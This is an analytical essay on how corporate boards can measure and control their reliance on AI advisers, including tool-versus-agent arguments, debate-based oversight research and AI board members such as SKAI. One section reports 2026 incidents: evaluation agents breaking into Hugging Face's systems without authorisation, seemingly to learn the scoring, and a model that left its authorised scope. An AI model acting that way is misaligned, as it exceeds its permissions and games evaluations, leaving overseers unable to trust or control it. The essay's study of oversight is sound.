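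A board can't calculate d′ from its own votes, since it rarely learns which recommendations were wrong. It also makes too few decisions for its override rate to mean much. A board that rejects a quarter of AI recommendations in the long run has about a 32% chance of rejecting none of the next four. The override rate is more useful as a warning when the company knows how often the AI is wrong. If an audit finds that 10% of an assistant's answers contain serious errors and directors reject only 1% of its answers, they catch at most one bad answer in ten.

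### How long directors spend on the papers

Board portals can record how long a director has a document open. These records are better at showing that a director did not read a document than that she did. If she had a 400-page pack open for twelve minutes, she did not read it all in the portal, but if she had it open for thirteen hours, she may have read it or simply left it open.

A short recorded reading time may have an innocent explanation, such as the director having read a printed copy. Good preparation also doesn't always require reading everything. In the Star case, Justice Lee described directors practising a kind of "triage". As Corrs recounts, they read what appears central, scan what may be material and trust that management would have plainly flagged anything alarming. A director may well learn more from twenty minutes on the right appendix than from three hours on the front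 sections.

A record of which pages directors opened is therefore more informative than the total time. If the assistant's answer cites eleven pages and no director opens any of them before the vote, the board probably didn't check the answer, unless its directors read on paper.

### How far a director moves towards the advice

Psychologists measure reliance on numerical advice with the weight of advice:

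weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

Suppose a director values an acquisition target at $100 million, the AI's estimate is $140 million, and she settles on $130 million. The weight she gave the advice is (130 − 100)/(140 − 100), or 0.75. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it. If the AI's estimate matches her initial value, the denominator is zero and the weight is undefined.

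Giving the AI's estimate a weight of 0.75 could be close to ideal, even if it looks like too much deference. If the director's errors and the AI's are independent and neither is biased, the best combined estimate weights each estimate in inverse proportion to the square of its typical error. If her typical error is twice the AI's, the AI's estimate should get a weight of 4/(4 + 1), or 0.8. If the two are equally accurate, it should get 0.5. A board can't tell whether a weight is too high without knowing how accurate the director and the AI are.

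The average weight a director gives the AI's advice can also mislead. It is 0.5 for a director who adopts half of the AI's forecasts and ignores the rest, and for one who always splits the difference between her own forecast and the AI's, but the first may be telling good forecasts from bad ones. A better test is whether a director gives the advice less weight when it is poor. If she gives a weight of 0.8 to sound valuations of old targets and 0.2 to valuations that contain a planted mistake, she is distinguishing between them, whereas a weight of 0.5 for both would show that she is not.

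The measure requires numerical estimates, which a board can get even for a yes-or-no decision by asking each director how likely the deal is to meet its targets. A director who moves from 40% to 70% after the AI estimates 80% has again given it a weight of 0.75. The weight does not show whether a good argument persuaded her or she simply moved towards the AI's number.

### Seeded errors

The most direct way to measure whether people can spot errors is to plant some. Airports test security screeners this way, using software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage. A board can more safely plant errors in old board packs. It should not use live papers, because a director might vote on a false fact or stop trusting the company secretary.

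Suppose an outside tester gives a director 20 AI answers about old board packs, 8 of which contain a planted error. Some of the 8 contradict the page they cite, and others leave out a material fact. She rejects 6 of the 8 bad answers and 3 of the 12 good ones, so her sensitivity (d′) is about 1.35. Someone who rejected 9 answers at random would catch at least 6 of the bad ones only about 4% of the time. The test is good evidence that she can detect errors, but it gives only a rough idea of how well.

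Her score probably overstates how well she checks information on an ordinary evening, when she may not expect errors, because during the test she knows there are some to find. The test also measures her checking better than her business judgment, since a tester can plant a false renewal date but not a strategy that everyone will agree is wrong.

The tester could also give the whole board one answer with a planted error and watch the discussion. A board can fail this test even if one director spots the error, because the others may not listen to her. Directors may dislike having their mistakes counted and worry that a low score will come up in a lawsuit. Reporting only group results would make the testing more acceptable to them but would also hide a director who catches nothing.

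### Withholding the advice at random

A company can measure how much AI advice changes decisions by withholding it in randomly chosen cases. Researchers used this method in Dane County to test how risk scores affected judges' decisions. It works well for a bank with thousands of loan applications, but boards make too few decisions. If AI advice raised a board's approval rate from 50% to 70%, researchers would need about 90 decisions with advice and 90 without for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At ten major decisions a year, that would take 18 years.

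A board can instead choose at random which directors see the AI's answer before they record a provisional vote. On a board of eight, four could see it before that vote and four only afterwards. If all four who saw the answer first favour the deal and the other four oppose it, chance alone would produce that split 1 time in 70. If the first group votes three to one in favour and the second three to one against, chance alone would produce a split at least that lopsided 24% of the time. All the directors see the answer before the real vote, so none has to decide with less information than the others.

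Even a clear effect would not show that directors had stopped thinking. If the assistant led four of them to page 312 and the warning there changed their minds, it worked as the board intended. To find out whether reasons matter, the tester could run a practice exercise in which all directors see the same recommendation, but some see a sound reason for it and others see a reason that the cited page contradicts. If both groups follow the recommendation equally often, the reason probably has little effect on them. This is about as close as a board can get to testing influence, though the result applies only to the exercise and not to a real vote.

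### What first views and written reasons can prove

A record of what a director thought before she consulted the AI can be useful evidence, and making it can reduce her reliance on the AI. Suppose she writes that she opposes a deal because its price assumes that the largest customer will stay, then reads the AI's answer the next day. If the answer also recommends against the deal and she votes no, the record shows that her view did not come from that answer, which her vote alone could not show. If she votes yes, the record at least shows that something changed her mind.

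A director can easily defeat this control by asking a private chatbot before she writes anything. She could also write that she is "broadly supportive, subject to discussion", which is consistent with any vote. Asking her for a probability and a fact that would change her mind makes it harder to be this vague. Even if she consults no chatbot, AI may still shape her first view if management used it to write the papers she read.

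A director's written reasons are weak evidence of independent judgment by themselves, because a language model can produce them in seconds. They are stronger if they include something relevant that was missing from the AI's answer, such as a figure from an appendix or the director's own experience with a similar contract. Questions from colleagues are a better test because she has to answer them on the spot. Written reasons also need a reliable date, since those she first writes down after a lawsuit begins are of little use as evidence.

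### Minutes and prompt logs in court

Courts usually have to rely on minutes, and the Star case illustrates their importance and their limits. Corrs reports that Justice Lee rejected the business judgment rule as a defence for Star's continued relationship with the junket operator Suncity. He would have expected the minutes to record any conscious decision by the directors to maintain the relationship, and the basis for that decision. With one exception, he found little sign in the minutes of sustained scrutiny where the risks were obvious.

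The non-executives won anyway, although none of them, including the chair, gave evidence. ASIC had the burden of proof and could not meet it. Poor minutes are therefore most dangerous to directors when the directors bear that burden, as they do under Australia's business judgment rule.

Minutes also describe the board as a body, so the sentence "The board considered the AI analysis and resolved to approve the acquisition" would be equally accurate for eight careful directors and for eight who had read one paragraph. Corrs does not think minutes should become lengthy transcripts. A few more lines could cover the main reasons for the decision, the main risk, and any question that management had to look into before answering.

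A prompt log can be much more detailed. If it shows that a director asked which customers could leave, opened page 312 and then requested the contract, it is strong evidence that she examined the matter. If it shows one question and a vote ten minutes later, it suggests that she did not. A director who uses the assistant will therefore leave more evidence of whether she exercised independent judgment than one who reads on paper. However, the log covers only her use of the software, so it would not include an hour she spent thinking about the matter on the train.

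Detailed records can hurt a careful director too. If she wrote on Tuesday that the largest customer might leave and voted yes on Thursday, opposing counsel will say that she knew the danger. A note recording that management produced the customer's signed renewal on Wednesday would be an excellent defence. Without it, her record of her first view may be the most damaging evidence against her, and a cautious lawyer might advise her to write less.

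It is even more dangerous to delete records once a lawsuit is likely. In American federal courts, if a judge finds that a party destroyed electronic records to keep them from an opponent, the judge may presume that the records were unfavourable to that party.

### When the record is staged

Directors have a reason to produce any record that protects them, whether or not they did the work it describes. Montagnani and Passador warn that the AI Act's paperwork could turn oversight into a performance. They borrow the phrase "rituals of verification" from Michael Power's 1997 book on the spread of auditing.

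Yet they also want directors to document more. Board Agenda reports that they propose limiting the protection of the business judgment rule to directors who engage critically with AI tools, demand traceability and document their reasons for relying on the tools. They would presumably want courts to look for real engagement behind the documents, but a judge who reads the file three years later may struggle to tell whether there was any, especially now that AI can write the file. If a director asked her AI assistant for three sceptical questions, read them out at the meeting and ignored the answers, the minutes would still accurately record that she had challenged management.

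Numerical targets are just as easy to meet without doing the work. If a company required its reviewers to reject at least 10% of AI outputs, Reviewer B would easily meet the target. Directors could meet a minimum reading time by leaving the document open without reading it.

A review is harder to fake when it includes planted errors, because the reviewer doesn't know where they are. A board can also look outside its own paperwork for the effects of directors' questions. If a question led management to renegotiate a clause, lower its offer or withdraw a proposal, other documents will confirm it. A board that can't find an example from the past two years may have excellent managers, but it should also consider whether its questions are only for show.

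### A protocol for major decisions

A board can't apply all these methods to every item on its agenda. It could reserve them for perhaps six decisions a year that would be costly to reverse:

1. Until a director has recorded her first view, the board's assistant only searches the papers and quotes from them. It does not summarise or recommend.
2. The first view consists of a provisional vote, the probability that the proposal will meet its targets, her main reason, and a fact that would change her mind.
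3. After she has read the AI's full answer, she updates the probability and names the page or fact that moved her, if any did.
4. At the meeting, the chair reads out the range of first views and asks every director for reasons, including those who agree with the AI.
5. The minutes record the decision, the main reasons and risks, the unanswered questions, and how the board used AI. The company secretary follows up the questions.
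6. Once a year, an outside tester who reports to a board committee runs a two-hour exercise with seeded errors in old packs.

If the second and third steps take each director fifteen minutes per decision, a board of eight will spend 12 hours a year on them and 16 on the exercise, a total of three and a half hours per director. That is much less than the thirteen hours it takes to read one long pack.

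The protocol can't stop a director from consulting a private chatbot before she records her first view, though she may be less inclined to if the approved assistant is good at finding passages. It also can't correct a false board pack, which would mislead even a director who followed every step. In an emergency, such as a takeover bid that expires the next morning, the board may have to skip some steps and record why. After a few years, directors may fill in their first views mechanically. The tester could look for this by checking whether the probabilities vary between proposals and whether directors ever change their minds.

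These records may be enough for a court, because judges in civil cases generally decide on the balance of probabilities. Full domination is a stricter standard, because it requires that the AI affected the vote only through the director's own judgment. Even her honest testimony can't show whether she met it, because she may have been influenced by a slant in the AI's output without noticing it, as most participants were in the experiments on opinionated writing assistants.

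## Can AI remain an instrument when it acts alone or judges better?

The controls described so far suit an assistant that answers a question and then waits. Directors may also come to rely on AI that acts without waiting for them, which would leave them less time to reject its output, or on AI that judges a proposal better than they do, which would give them less reason to.

### The case for keeping AI a tool

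The computer scientist Joanna Bryson argued in *Robots Should Be Slaves* (2010) that people should treat robots as property, with no legal or moral responsibility. People own these machines and determine their goals, directly or by choosing how the machines learn. Treating a machine as a person therefore shifts responsibility away from its owners and makers. On Bryson's view, a board that calls its AI assistant a colleague is confused about who is responsible for the assistant's advice.

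Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more empirical case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), comparing AI to earlier general technologies such as electricity. They expect companies to adopt AI slowly where errors have serious consequences, because each use needs its own testing, and they point out that a business gains little from a system it can't control. They also note that a company can control AI without inspecting every output, by limiting what a system can access, monitoring it for unusual behaviour, and installing circuit breakers that stop it automatically. They predict that a growing share of human work will consist of this kind of control.

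Bryson's argument supports the legal and normative claims about control but gives little support to the causal one, since people can own a tool that they don't control. Narayanan and Kapoor address the causal claim, but for whole economies over decades. Even if they are right, a particular board could still follow a slanted summary at a single meeting.

They also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Hackenburg and colleagues have since found that AI can out-persuade elite debaters on policy questions. This makes the prediction about persuasion look less likely to hold, but doesn't refute it, because people can change their minds about a policy without acting against their own interests.

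### Tools, agents and competition

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), the mathematician Norbert Wiener accepted that people can criticise what a machine does, but warned that their criticism may come too late if the machine works faster than they do. If they can't interfere once it has started, they need to be sure beforehand that the purpose they gave it is the one they really want.

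Suppose a board lets an AI system trade currencies to protect the company against changes in exchange rates. At one trade a minute for eight hours a day, the system makes about 30,000 trades between two quarterly meetings. The directors can switch it off at any time, but the company may already have lost money by the time they have a reason to.

Wiener also compared intelligent machines to slaves, whose owners want them to be both clever and obedient. "Complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together," he wrote. Bryson would reply that a machine's obedience depends on how people design it. That reply was stronger when programmers wrote out a machine's rules. Developers now train language models on examples and ratings, and have to test the models to find out how they behave.

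Holden Karnofsky, then at the charity evaluator GiveWell, distinguished tools from agents in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012). Both calculate which action would best achieve a goal. An agent then carries out the action, while a tool shows it to the user along with its likely consequences and the alternatives. Google Maps, for instance, proposes a route but doesn't drive the car. Karnofsky thought that even very powerful AI might be built as a tool and be safer as a result.

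The distinction is useful, but a director who looks at the proposed route still sees only what the software displays. An AI that never acts can determine a vote, because the directors base their decision on the information it supplies.

The writer Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that tool AIs will lose out to agent AIs. His economic argument is that a person who has to approve every step is slow and expensive, so companies that remove the person will outcompete those that don't. His technical argument is that a system that can choose its own actions, such as which data to look up or which calculation to run next, will learn more and give better answers than one that must work with whatever it receives.

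The technical argument already applies to board assistants. An assistant that searches the pack once for passages that "support" the acquisition may miss the warning on page 312. It is more likely to find the warning if it can search again on its own when the first search returns nothing about customers. Most directors would welcome that, although it makes the assistant slightly more of an agent.

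The economic argument is weaker for boards, because an acquisition takes months and the company gains little if the directors approve it a day sooner. It is stronger for management, which makes thousands of smaller decisions on prices, stock and credit. If agents take over many of these decisions, the board will supervise a company that acts faster than its managers can report, even if the board's own assistant only answers questions.

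### What the incidents of 2026 show

Two events in 2026 made Wiener's worry more concrete. In July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without authorisation. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, concluded in August that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. In September, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

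These events are good evidence that a developer's instructions don't reliably confine capable agents, even when the developer is watching for trouble. A board that approves agents for company use should therefore ask what an agent can do as well as what it has been told to do.

The July incident is poor evidence about a tool that summarises board papers. The agents involved could run programs and reach other computers, whereas an assistant that only receives and returns text cannot break into anything. Its likely faults are omission, exaggeration and slant, and the incident provides no information about how often those occur.

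However, the same model may power both kinds of product, which differ mostly in the permissions the software gives it. A vendor could use a routine update to let the assistant send emails or book meetings. Directors should ask for a list of everything the assistant can do without a person's approval, and the board should treat any addition as a material change.

### An AI that only explains and predicts

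*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" designed to be less likely to become an agent. It would have no goals in the world. One part would generate theories to explain the available observations. The other would answer questions with probabilities, weighing each theory by how probable it is.

Suppose a takeover target's sales have been steady for three years. The system might give a 50% probability to the theory that customers are loyal, 30% to the theory that long contracts hold them in place, and 20% to the theory that one exceptional order hid a decline. If the chance of a fall in sales next year is 10%, 20% and 80% under these theories, the overall chance is

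(0.5 × 0.1) + (0.3 × 0.2) + (0.2 × 0.8) = 27%

An ordinary assistant might repeat the most popular explanation and call the sales stable. The Scientist AI is also meant to explain what people write instead of imitating it. It would treat management's statement that customers are loyal as an observation with several possible causes, one of which is that management wants the deal. This would be a considerable improvement on an assistant that assumes the board pack is accurate.

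Bengio and his colleagues also suggest using such a system as a guardrail for agents. It would estimate the probability that an agent's proposed action will cause harm, and the software would block the action if the estimate was too high.

The objections to tool AI apply here too. A user could ask which action is most likely to raise the share price and have another program carry out the answer, making the predictor part of an agent. Companies that prefer agents for their speed may not want a system that only predicts. A forecast can also change what it forecasts, for example if lenders hear that the AI has predicted a takeover will fail and withdraw their money. No computer can weigh every possible theory, so the probabilities would be approximations, and a board would struggle to tell good approximations from bad ones.

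Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, in 2025 to develop the idea, which is still mainly a research programme. Even if it succeeds, somebody will have to choose the observations and ask the question. An honest predictor that works only from management's papers cannot account for a customer dispute that none of them mentions, except through general uncertainty in its predictions.

### Checking an adviser that knows more than the board

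A director can check an answer by working it out again, following the reasoning, or relying on the adviser's record. Following the reasoning is often much easier than producing it, just as someone who could not have found a clause in a 400-page pack can confirm it in a minute once shown the page.

The method fails when no short chain of reasons leads to the answer. An AI might rate an acquisition as risky because of a faint pattern across thousands of earlier deals. The rating could be right even if the director found nothing to check. A chess player has the same problem when a computer recommends a strange move, but he can play it and see what happens within the hour, while a board would have to buy the company to find out whether the rating was right.

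As a remedy, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018) that two AI systems argue for opposite answers before a judge who knows less than either. Irving and colleagues expect lying to be harder than refuting a lie, because the opponent can point to the weakest step in a false argument and the judge then has to assess only that step. A board that asks for one brief on each side of a deal gets only part of this benefit, because neither side responds to the other's arguments.

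Akbir Khan and colleagues tested the idea in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Human judges chose between two answers to a question about a long story they could not read. Two language models that could read it each defended one answer, and software marked their quotations as genuine when they matched the text. The judges chose correctly 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help. They also did better than judges who heard from a single AI adviser, which argued for the wrong answer half the time. Judges became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive, which is encouraging because a persuasive adviser working alone would be more dangerous.

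Those models are now old, and the task suited debate unusually well because the text contained the answer, one of the two options was right, and the judges could trust the quotations. Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried debate on a wider range of tasks in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024), with weaker AI models as the judges. When the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, the judge answered more accurately after a debate than on its own. On other tasks the results were mixed.

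A board should therefore expect a debate to help more in establishing whether the largest customer can leave after a change of ownership than in deciding whether to buy the company. The first question resembles Khan's because the debaters can quote the contract that answers it. The second depends on future events and on how much risk the directors want to take.

### Can an AI board outperform human ones?

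An experiment by INSEAD and the Wharton School is the best-known evidence that AI may already be better at a board's work than people are. *Aye, robot* (Stern, 2026) describes how researchers led by Stanislav Shekshnia and Valery Yakubovich gave the same agenda to six boards of human executives and one board of AI chatbots. INSEAD's summary, *Can AI Boards Outperform Human Ones?*, says that the boards discussed the same business case and that the AI directors followed normal board procedure and shared a structured memory.

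Independent experts and AI assessors then judged the boards on eight criteria: decision quality, how practical the decision was to implement, collective learning, directors' participation, use of facts, fairness of process, depth of exploration, and the chair's performance. The human boards also assessed themselves.

The AI board did better than the human boards under almost every heading. Assessors found that the human boards kept going back over their options, seldom set concrete targets and had not engaged much with the papers. The AI board cited figures from the documents, reconciled discrepancies between them and gave next steps for its decisions. It was weaker at the informal and interpersonal parts of governance, such as building trust.

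The comparison with unprepared humans is fair, because real directors often haven't read everything either. But none of the eight headings measures whether a decision was right, and nobody carried out the decisions to find out. A clear plan with targets and contingencies would score well even if it led the company into a bad market. Assessors could probably tell from the transcripts which board was made up of AIs, and AI assessors may favour text that resembles their own.

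One AI board is also a very small sample. Even if human and AI boards were equally good on average, the AI board would rank first of the seven boards under a given heading one time in seven by chance. The researchers could easily run the simulation many more times.

Tests that do measure outcomes take place in simulated companies, and their results conflict. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New research* (2024) reports that AI beat human participants on market share and profitability in a simulated car industry, but coped badly with unpredictable events. In *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (2026), two senior finance professionals ran a simulated company under the same conditions as the AI agents. Their company survived every run and scored $152.2 million, while the best AI agent survived 80% of its runs and scored $78.8 million. The paper attributes the gap to the agents' poor allocation of resources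 over a long period, although they could analyse a situation.

This result is not conclusive either, because the sample was only two people and the best agent used Qwen3.5-9B, a fairly small model. *Can LLMs Be CEOs?* (2026) has no human participants to compare with AI, but it warns that AI models can bring their own biases to strategy, such as a tendency to choose the cautious option. On present evidence, AI seems better than most boards at using the facts in its documents, but nobody has shown that it makes better major decisions.

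A board makes too few decisions to learn from its own experience whether an AI judges better than its directors. If the directors are right about 60% of proposals and the AI is right about 70%, the board would need about 360 decisions, or 36 years at ten a year, for a good chance of detecting the difference. It would also never learn how the proposals it rejected would have turned out. A bank that makes thousands of small loans can make the same comparison in months, at least for the loans it grants.

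### Who should decide when the AI is more accurate?

Suppose a company has good evidence that AI is more accurate than its directors at some task. A director who overrules the AI without being able to tell when it is wrong will cost the company money, and shareholders and employees will bear most of the loss.

In a survey of several legal systems, which Board Agenda reported on in 2023, the legal scholar Floris Mertens suggests that the expectation that directors inform themselves "may very well evolve into the duty to rely on the output of AI", because AI may be better than people at some kinds of analysis. He expects such a legal duty mainly where decisions are based on data analysis, although he thinks Delaware case law already contains the beginnings of one. He does not expect AI to replace directors, since most legal systems require them to be natural persons.

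"Rely" could mean that directors must consult AI, which would add one more source to those a careful director already uses and leave her judgment intact. It could also mean that they must follow its advice, which would conflict with their duty of independent judgment. A compromise that required them to explain any departure from the advice would give them the same reason to agree with the software that Polish caseworkers had.

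Mertens's restriction to data analysis fits the evidence problem. A court could reasonably ask why a bank's board ignored a credit model with a long, tested record, but not why a board ignored a chatbot's assessment of a merger, because nobody knows how accurate such assessments are.

Accuracy also presupposes a goal. IoD NZ's *The AI director that never cast a vote* (2026) reports consultant Brandon Hutcheson's account of a European family company that gave AI a seat at its board meetings but no vote. The board was deciding what to do with €600 million in reserves, which the AI treated as money to invest for the best return. The family valued the reserves because they made it possible to refuse a takeover or outside investors. Greater accuracy about returns would not have settled which aim was right.

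The same board was considering a €140 million plan to automate its two largest plants. According to Hutcheson, the AI traced the directors' reluctance to a failed project 20 years earlier, which the minutes of the past decade mentioned 17 times. But the AI missed what the plant meant to its town, where the company was the largest employer within a hundred miles. A director from the family's third generation raised this, and the board spread the programme over four years instead of three. Hutcheson sells such systems and doesn't name the company, so his account is an illustration, not evidence that the systems work.

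Directors are also needed so that somebody can be held responsible. Joanne McEnteggart of the fund-services firm IQ-EQ, whom Birchall interviewed, points out that a bot can't be personally liable in law and that nobody can vouch that it is fit and proper to sit on a board. This is a good reason to keep a person answerable for each decision, but only weak support for having her make it, because a director can answer for a credit model she never overrules, just as she now answers for employees' work.

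For routine decisions with a tested record, the board can therefore keep its final say over the rules and leave individual cases to the model. It would decide which loans the model may grant, what the bank is trying to achieve, how large a loss will stop the system automatically, and who tests it. This is close to the control that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. It also makes Wiener's warning more important, because an error in the purpose will affect every case decided before the next review. Yakubovich, in his interview with Stern, likewise warns that a single AI mistake can escalate exponentially, and asks where to put people so that they catch it.

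Boards seem aware that they need to settle which decisions should stay with people. Birchall cites a survey by the software company Board Intelligence of more than 400 directors, chief executives and finance chiefs, in which 49% of directors said their board was actively reviewing this question. For most of the major decisions that boards keep for themselves, such as acquisitions and the choice of a chief executive, nobody can yet show that AI is more accurate, so the case for giving up the final say is weakest there.

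### Would an AI director be independent?

A different argument for AI directors concerns loyalty. Zhaoyi Li argues in *Artificial Fiduciaries* that AI systems should serve as independent directors with voting rights. Jack Resnick, a law student at Stanford, defends her proposal in an ECGI blog post. Independent directors are supposed to supervise management without bias, but they usually need management's approval to be appointed, and many move in the same social circles as the executives. An AI has no friendships on the board or career interests that could bias its supervision.

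Resnick's example is the payments company Block, whose board approved the purchase of Tidal, a struggling music service, for $300 million. Tidal belonged to the musician Jay-Z, a friend of Block's chief executive, Jack Dorsey. A court called the purchase "by all accounts, a terrible business decision" but dismissed a shareholder's lawsuit because friendship alone does not disqualify a director in Delaware. Resnick answers the objection that AI is biased too by arguing that people can audit and correct an algorithm but cannot correct a friendship.

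He has a point about testing. Testers could give an AI two prompts that differ only in whether the seller is the chief executive's friend, and see whether it favours the friend. They could not test a human director this way, because she would remember the first version.

But it is doubtful that the AI would be independent of management. It has no personal ties, but somebody chooses it, pays for it, writes its instructions and supplies its documents. If management does these things, the AI depends on management more completely than any human director does. A chair whom INSEAD Knowledge interviewed asked how AI trained only on management's data could make a board more independent of management. Anyone who can patch the algorithm to remove a bias can also use that access to suppress its objections.

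A human director who distrusts the board papers can telephone a former employee, hire a lawyer or resign in protest, but an AI can do only what its operators have enabled it to do. According to Birchall, one chief executive told the head of the software company Diligent, half joking, that he would immediately replace a couple of his board members with AI. If chief executives made that choice, they would be selecting their own supervisors.

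Kamalnath (2020), in *The Perennial Quest for Board Independence*, argues that the rules on independence have mostly dealt with directors' financial ties and neglected independence of mind, which friendships formed over long service can erode. Her more modest proposal is that AI could help by finding important facts in large board packs, so that human directors rely less on management to point them out. This gives the board an adviser without social ties and doesn't require giving AI a vote.

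Li's argument is strongest for transactions like Tidal, where personal loyalty is the main danger. A company could ask a tested AI, configured by someone outside management, for an opinion on such a deal and publish that opinion to shareholders. If the AI advised against the purchase, the directors could still approve it, but shareholders would know they had gone against the advice.

### Vital and SKAI: votes and publicity

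Boards have announced AI members several times, and it is often unclear what the announcement meant. Accounts differ on whether Vital, the algorithm that Deep Knowledge Ventures put on its board in 2014, had a vote. Bell says it did not, while Kamalnath, citing the BBC, writes that the firm let it vote, as do Bana and Julka (2026) in *The rise of AI board members*. Bana and Julka add that Vital helped to steer the firm away from financial collapse, but supporting that claim would require knowing which investments the firm would otherwise have made.

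Noel Sharkey, a professor at the University of Sheffield, called the vote a gimmick at the time. He saw no difference between an algorithm that votes and one that makes a suggestion the board then votes on. He was probably right about a single vote, but Vital apparently held a veto over investments, and a veto is more powerful than one vote among several.

SKAI is better documented. Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, whose sole shareholder is the government, appointed this AI system to its board in 2025. Samruk-Kazyna's *First in the Region* (2025) calls SKAI a "digital independent member" with voting rights and describes how it analyses regulations and the board's decisions since 2008. Samruk-Kazyna's *Olzhas Bektenov to Hold a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (2025) reports that SKAI took part in a meeting on 17 October, chaired by the prime minister, at which directors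 reviewed the fund's results for the first nine months of the year.

Birchall recounts that the fund's chief executive told reporters SKAI "voted on all the items" at its first meeting. BAQ.KZ's *SKAI в "Самрук-Казына"* (2026), a Russian-language news report, quotes Ablaikhan Ospanov, the fund's managing director for digitalisation, in more detail. By early January 2026 SKAI had sat in six meetings, each with three to seven questions, so it had voted between 18 and 42 times. It gave an opinion on each question and voted "for" on nearly all, as the other directors did.

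SKAI therefore did vote, in the sense that the fund asked it for a position and counted the answer, but this does not establish whether the vote had legal force. *В Казахстане сочли незаконным прецедент с назначением ИИ управленцем АО*, by the Russian news agency TASS, quotes a reply from Kazakhstan's financial regulator that an association of minority shareholders had published. The regulator said that only a natural person may be a director of a joint-stock company and that this rule is mandatory whoever owns the shares. It added that an independent director must have professional judgment and personal responsibility.

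According to Mondaq's *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors*, the fund defends the appointment by citing a special law that lets its sole shareholder elect the board. The article argues that this law settles who elects the directors but not who is eligible. It adds that people have to upload SKAI's papers, configure it and sign any written ballot for it, although the law forbids directors to delegate their work. It advises investors to get written assurances of compensation in case a court annuls a decision that SKAI took part in.

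SKAI's vote is also unlikely to have changed anything. Fergana, a news agency that covers Central Asia, lists six human directors alongside SKAI, so under simple majority voting SKAI's vote is decisive only if the humans split three to three. If each human director independently approves 95% of proposals, such a split happens about once in 470 votes. The media analyst Vyacheslav Polovinko told Fergana that people would set SKAI's prompts and that the public would never learn their wording.

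SKAI's independence is doubtful for the reasons that apply to AI directors in general, and for some specific to it. BAQ.KZ reports that the language model behind it belongs to the government's Ministry of Artificial Intelligence. It runs on a supercomputer developed by one of the fund's subsidiaries, according to Kazinform's *First in Central Asia* (2025). So the government, the shareholder SKAI is supposed to be independent of, owns its model, and the prime minister chairs the board it sits on.

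The fund certainly publicised the appointment. It presented SKAI to the president at a technology forum, and its chief executive, Nurlan Zhakupov, called the appointment a "quantum leap". SKAI remained on the board as a pilot, according to a 2026 filing that Birchall cites. Its future has been less certain since the authorities arrested Zhakupov in November and charged him with corruption. Reuters' *Kazakhstan appoints ex-Astana mayor to head sovereign wealth fund after corruption arrests* reports that the government named his successor on 1 December and that neither the accused nor their representatives could be reached for comment. The charges are unproven and are not evidence about SKAI's work.

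Other companies have given AI a non-voting role on their boards. International Holding Company in Abu Dhabi, for example, appointed an AI observer called Aiden Insight in 2024.

| System | Announced role | Vote | Reported influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vital, Hong Kong, 2014 | Board member | Accounts conflict | The board agreed not to invest without its support |
| Aiden Insight, Abu Dhabi, 2024 | Board observer | No | Offers data and recommendations during meetings |
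| SKAI, Kazakhstan, 2025 | Independent director | Yes, but the regulator considers the appointment unlawful | Voted with the other directors on nearly all items |
| Family company in Europe, as told by Hutcheson | Seat at meetings | No | The board sent back two recommendations for more evidence |

An AI's power over a board depends little on whether it has a vote. McEnteggart told Birchall that some boards have reportedly used AI to break a stalemate, which is usually the chair's job. If four directors favour a deal, four oppose it, and all eight agree to follow the AI's recommendation, the AI has made the decision, even though the minutes will record it as the board's resolution.
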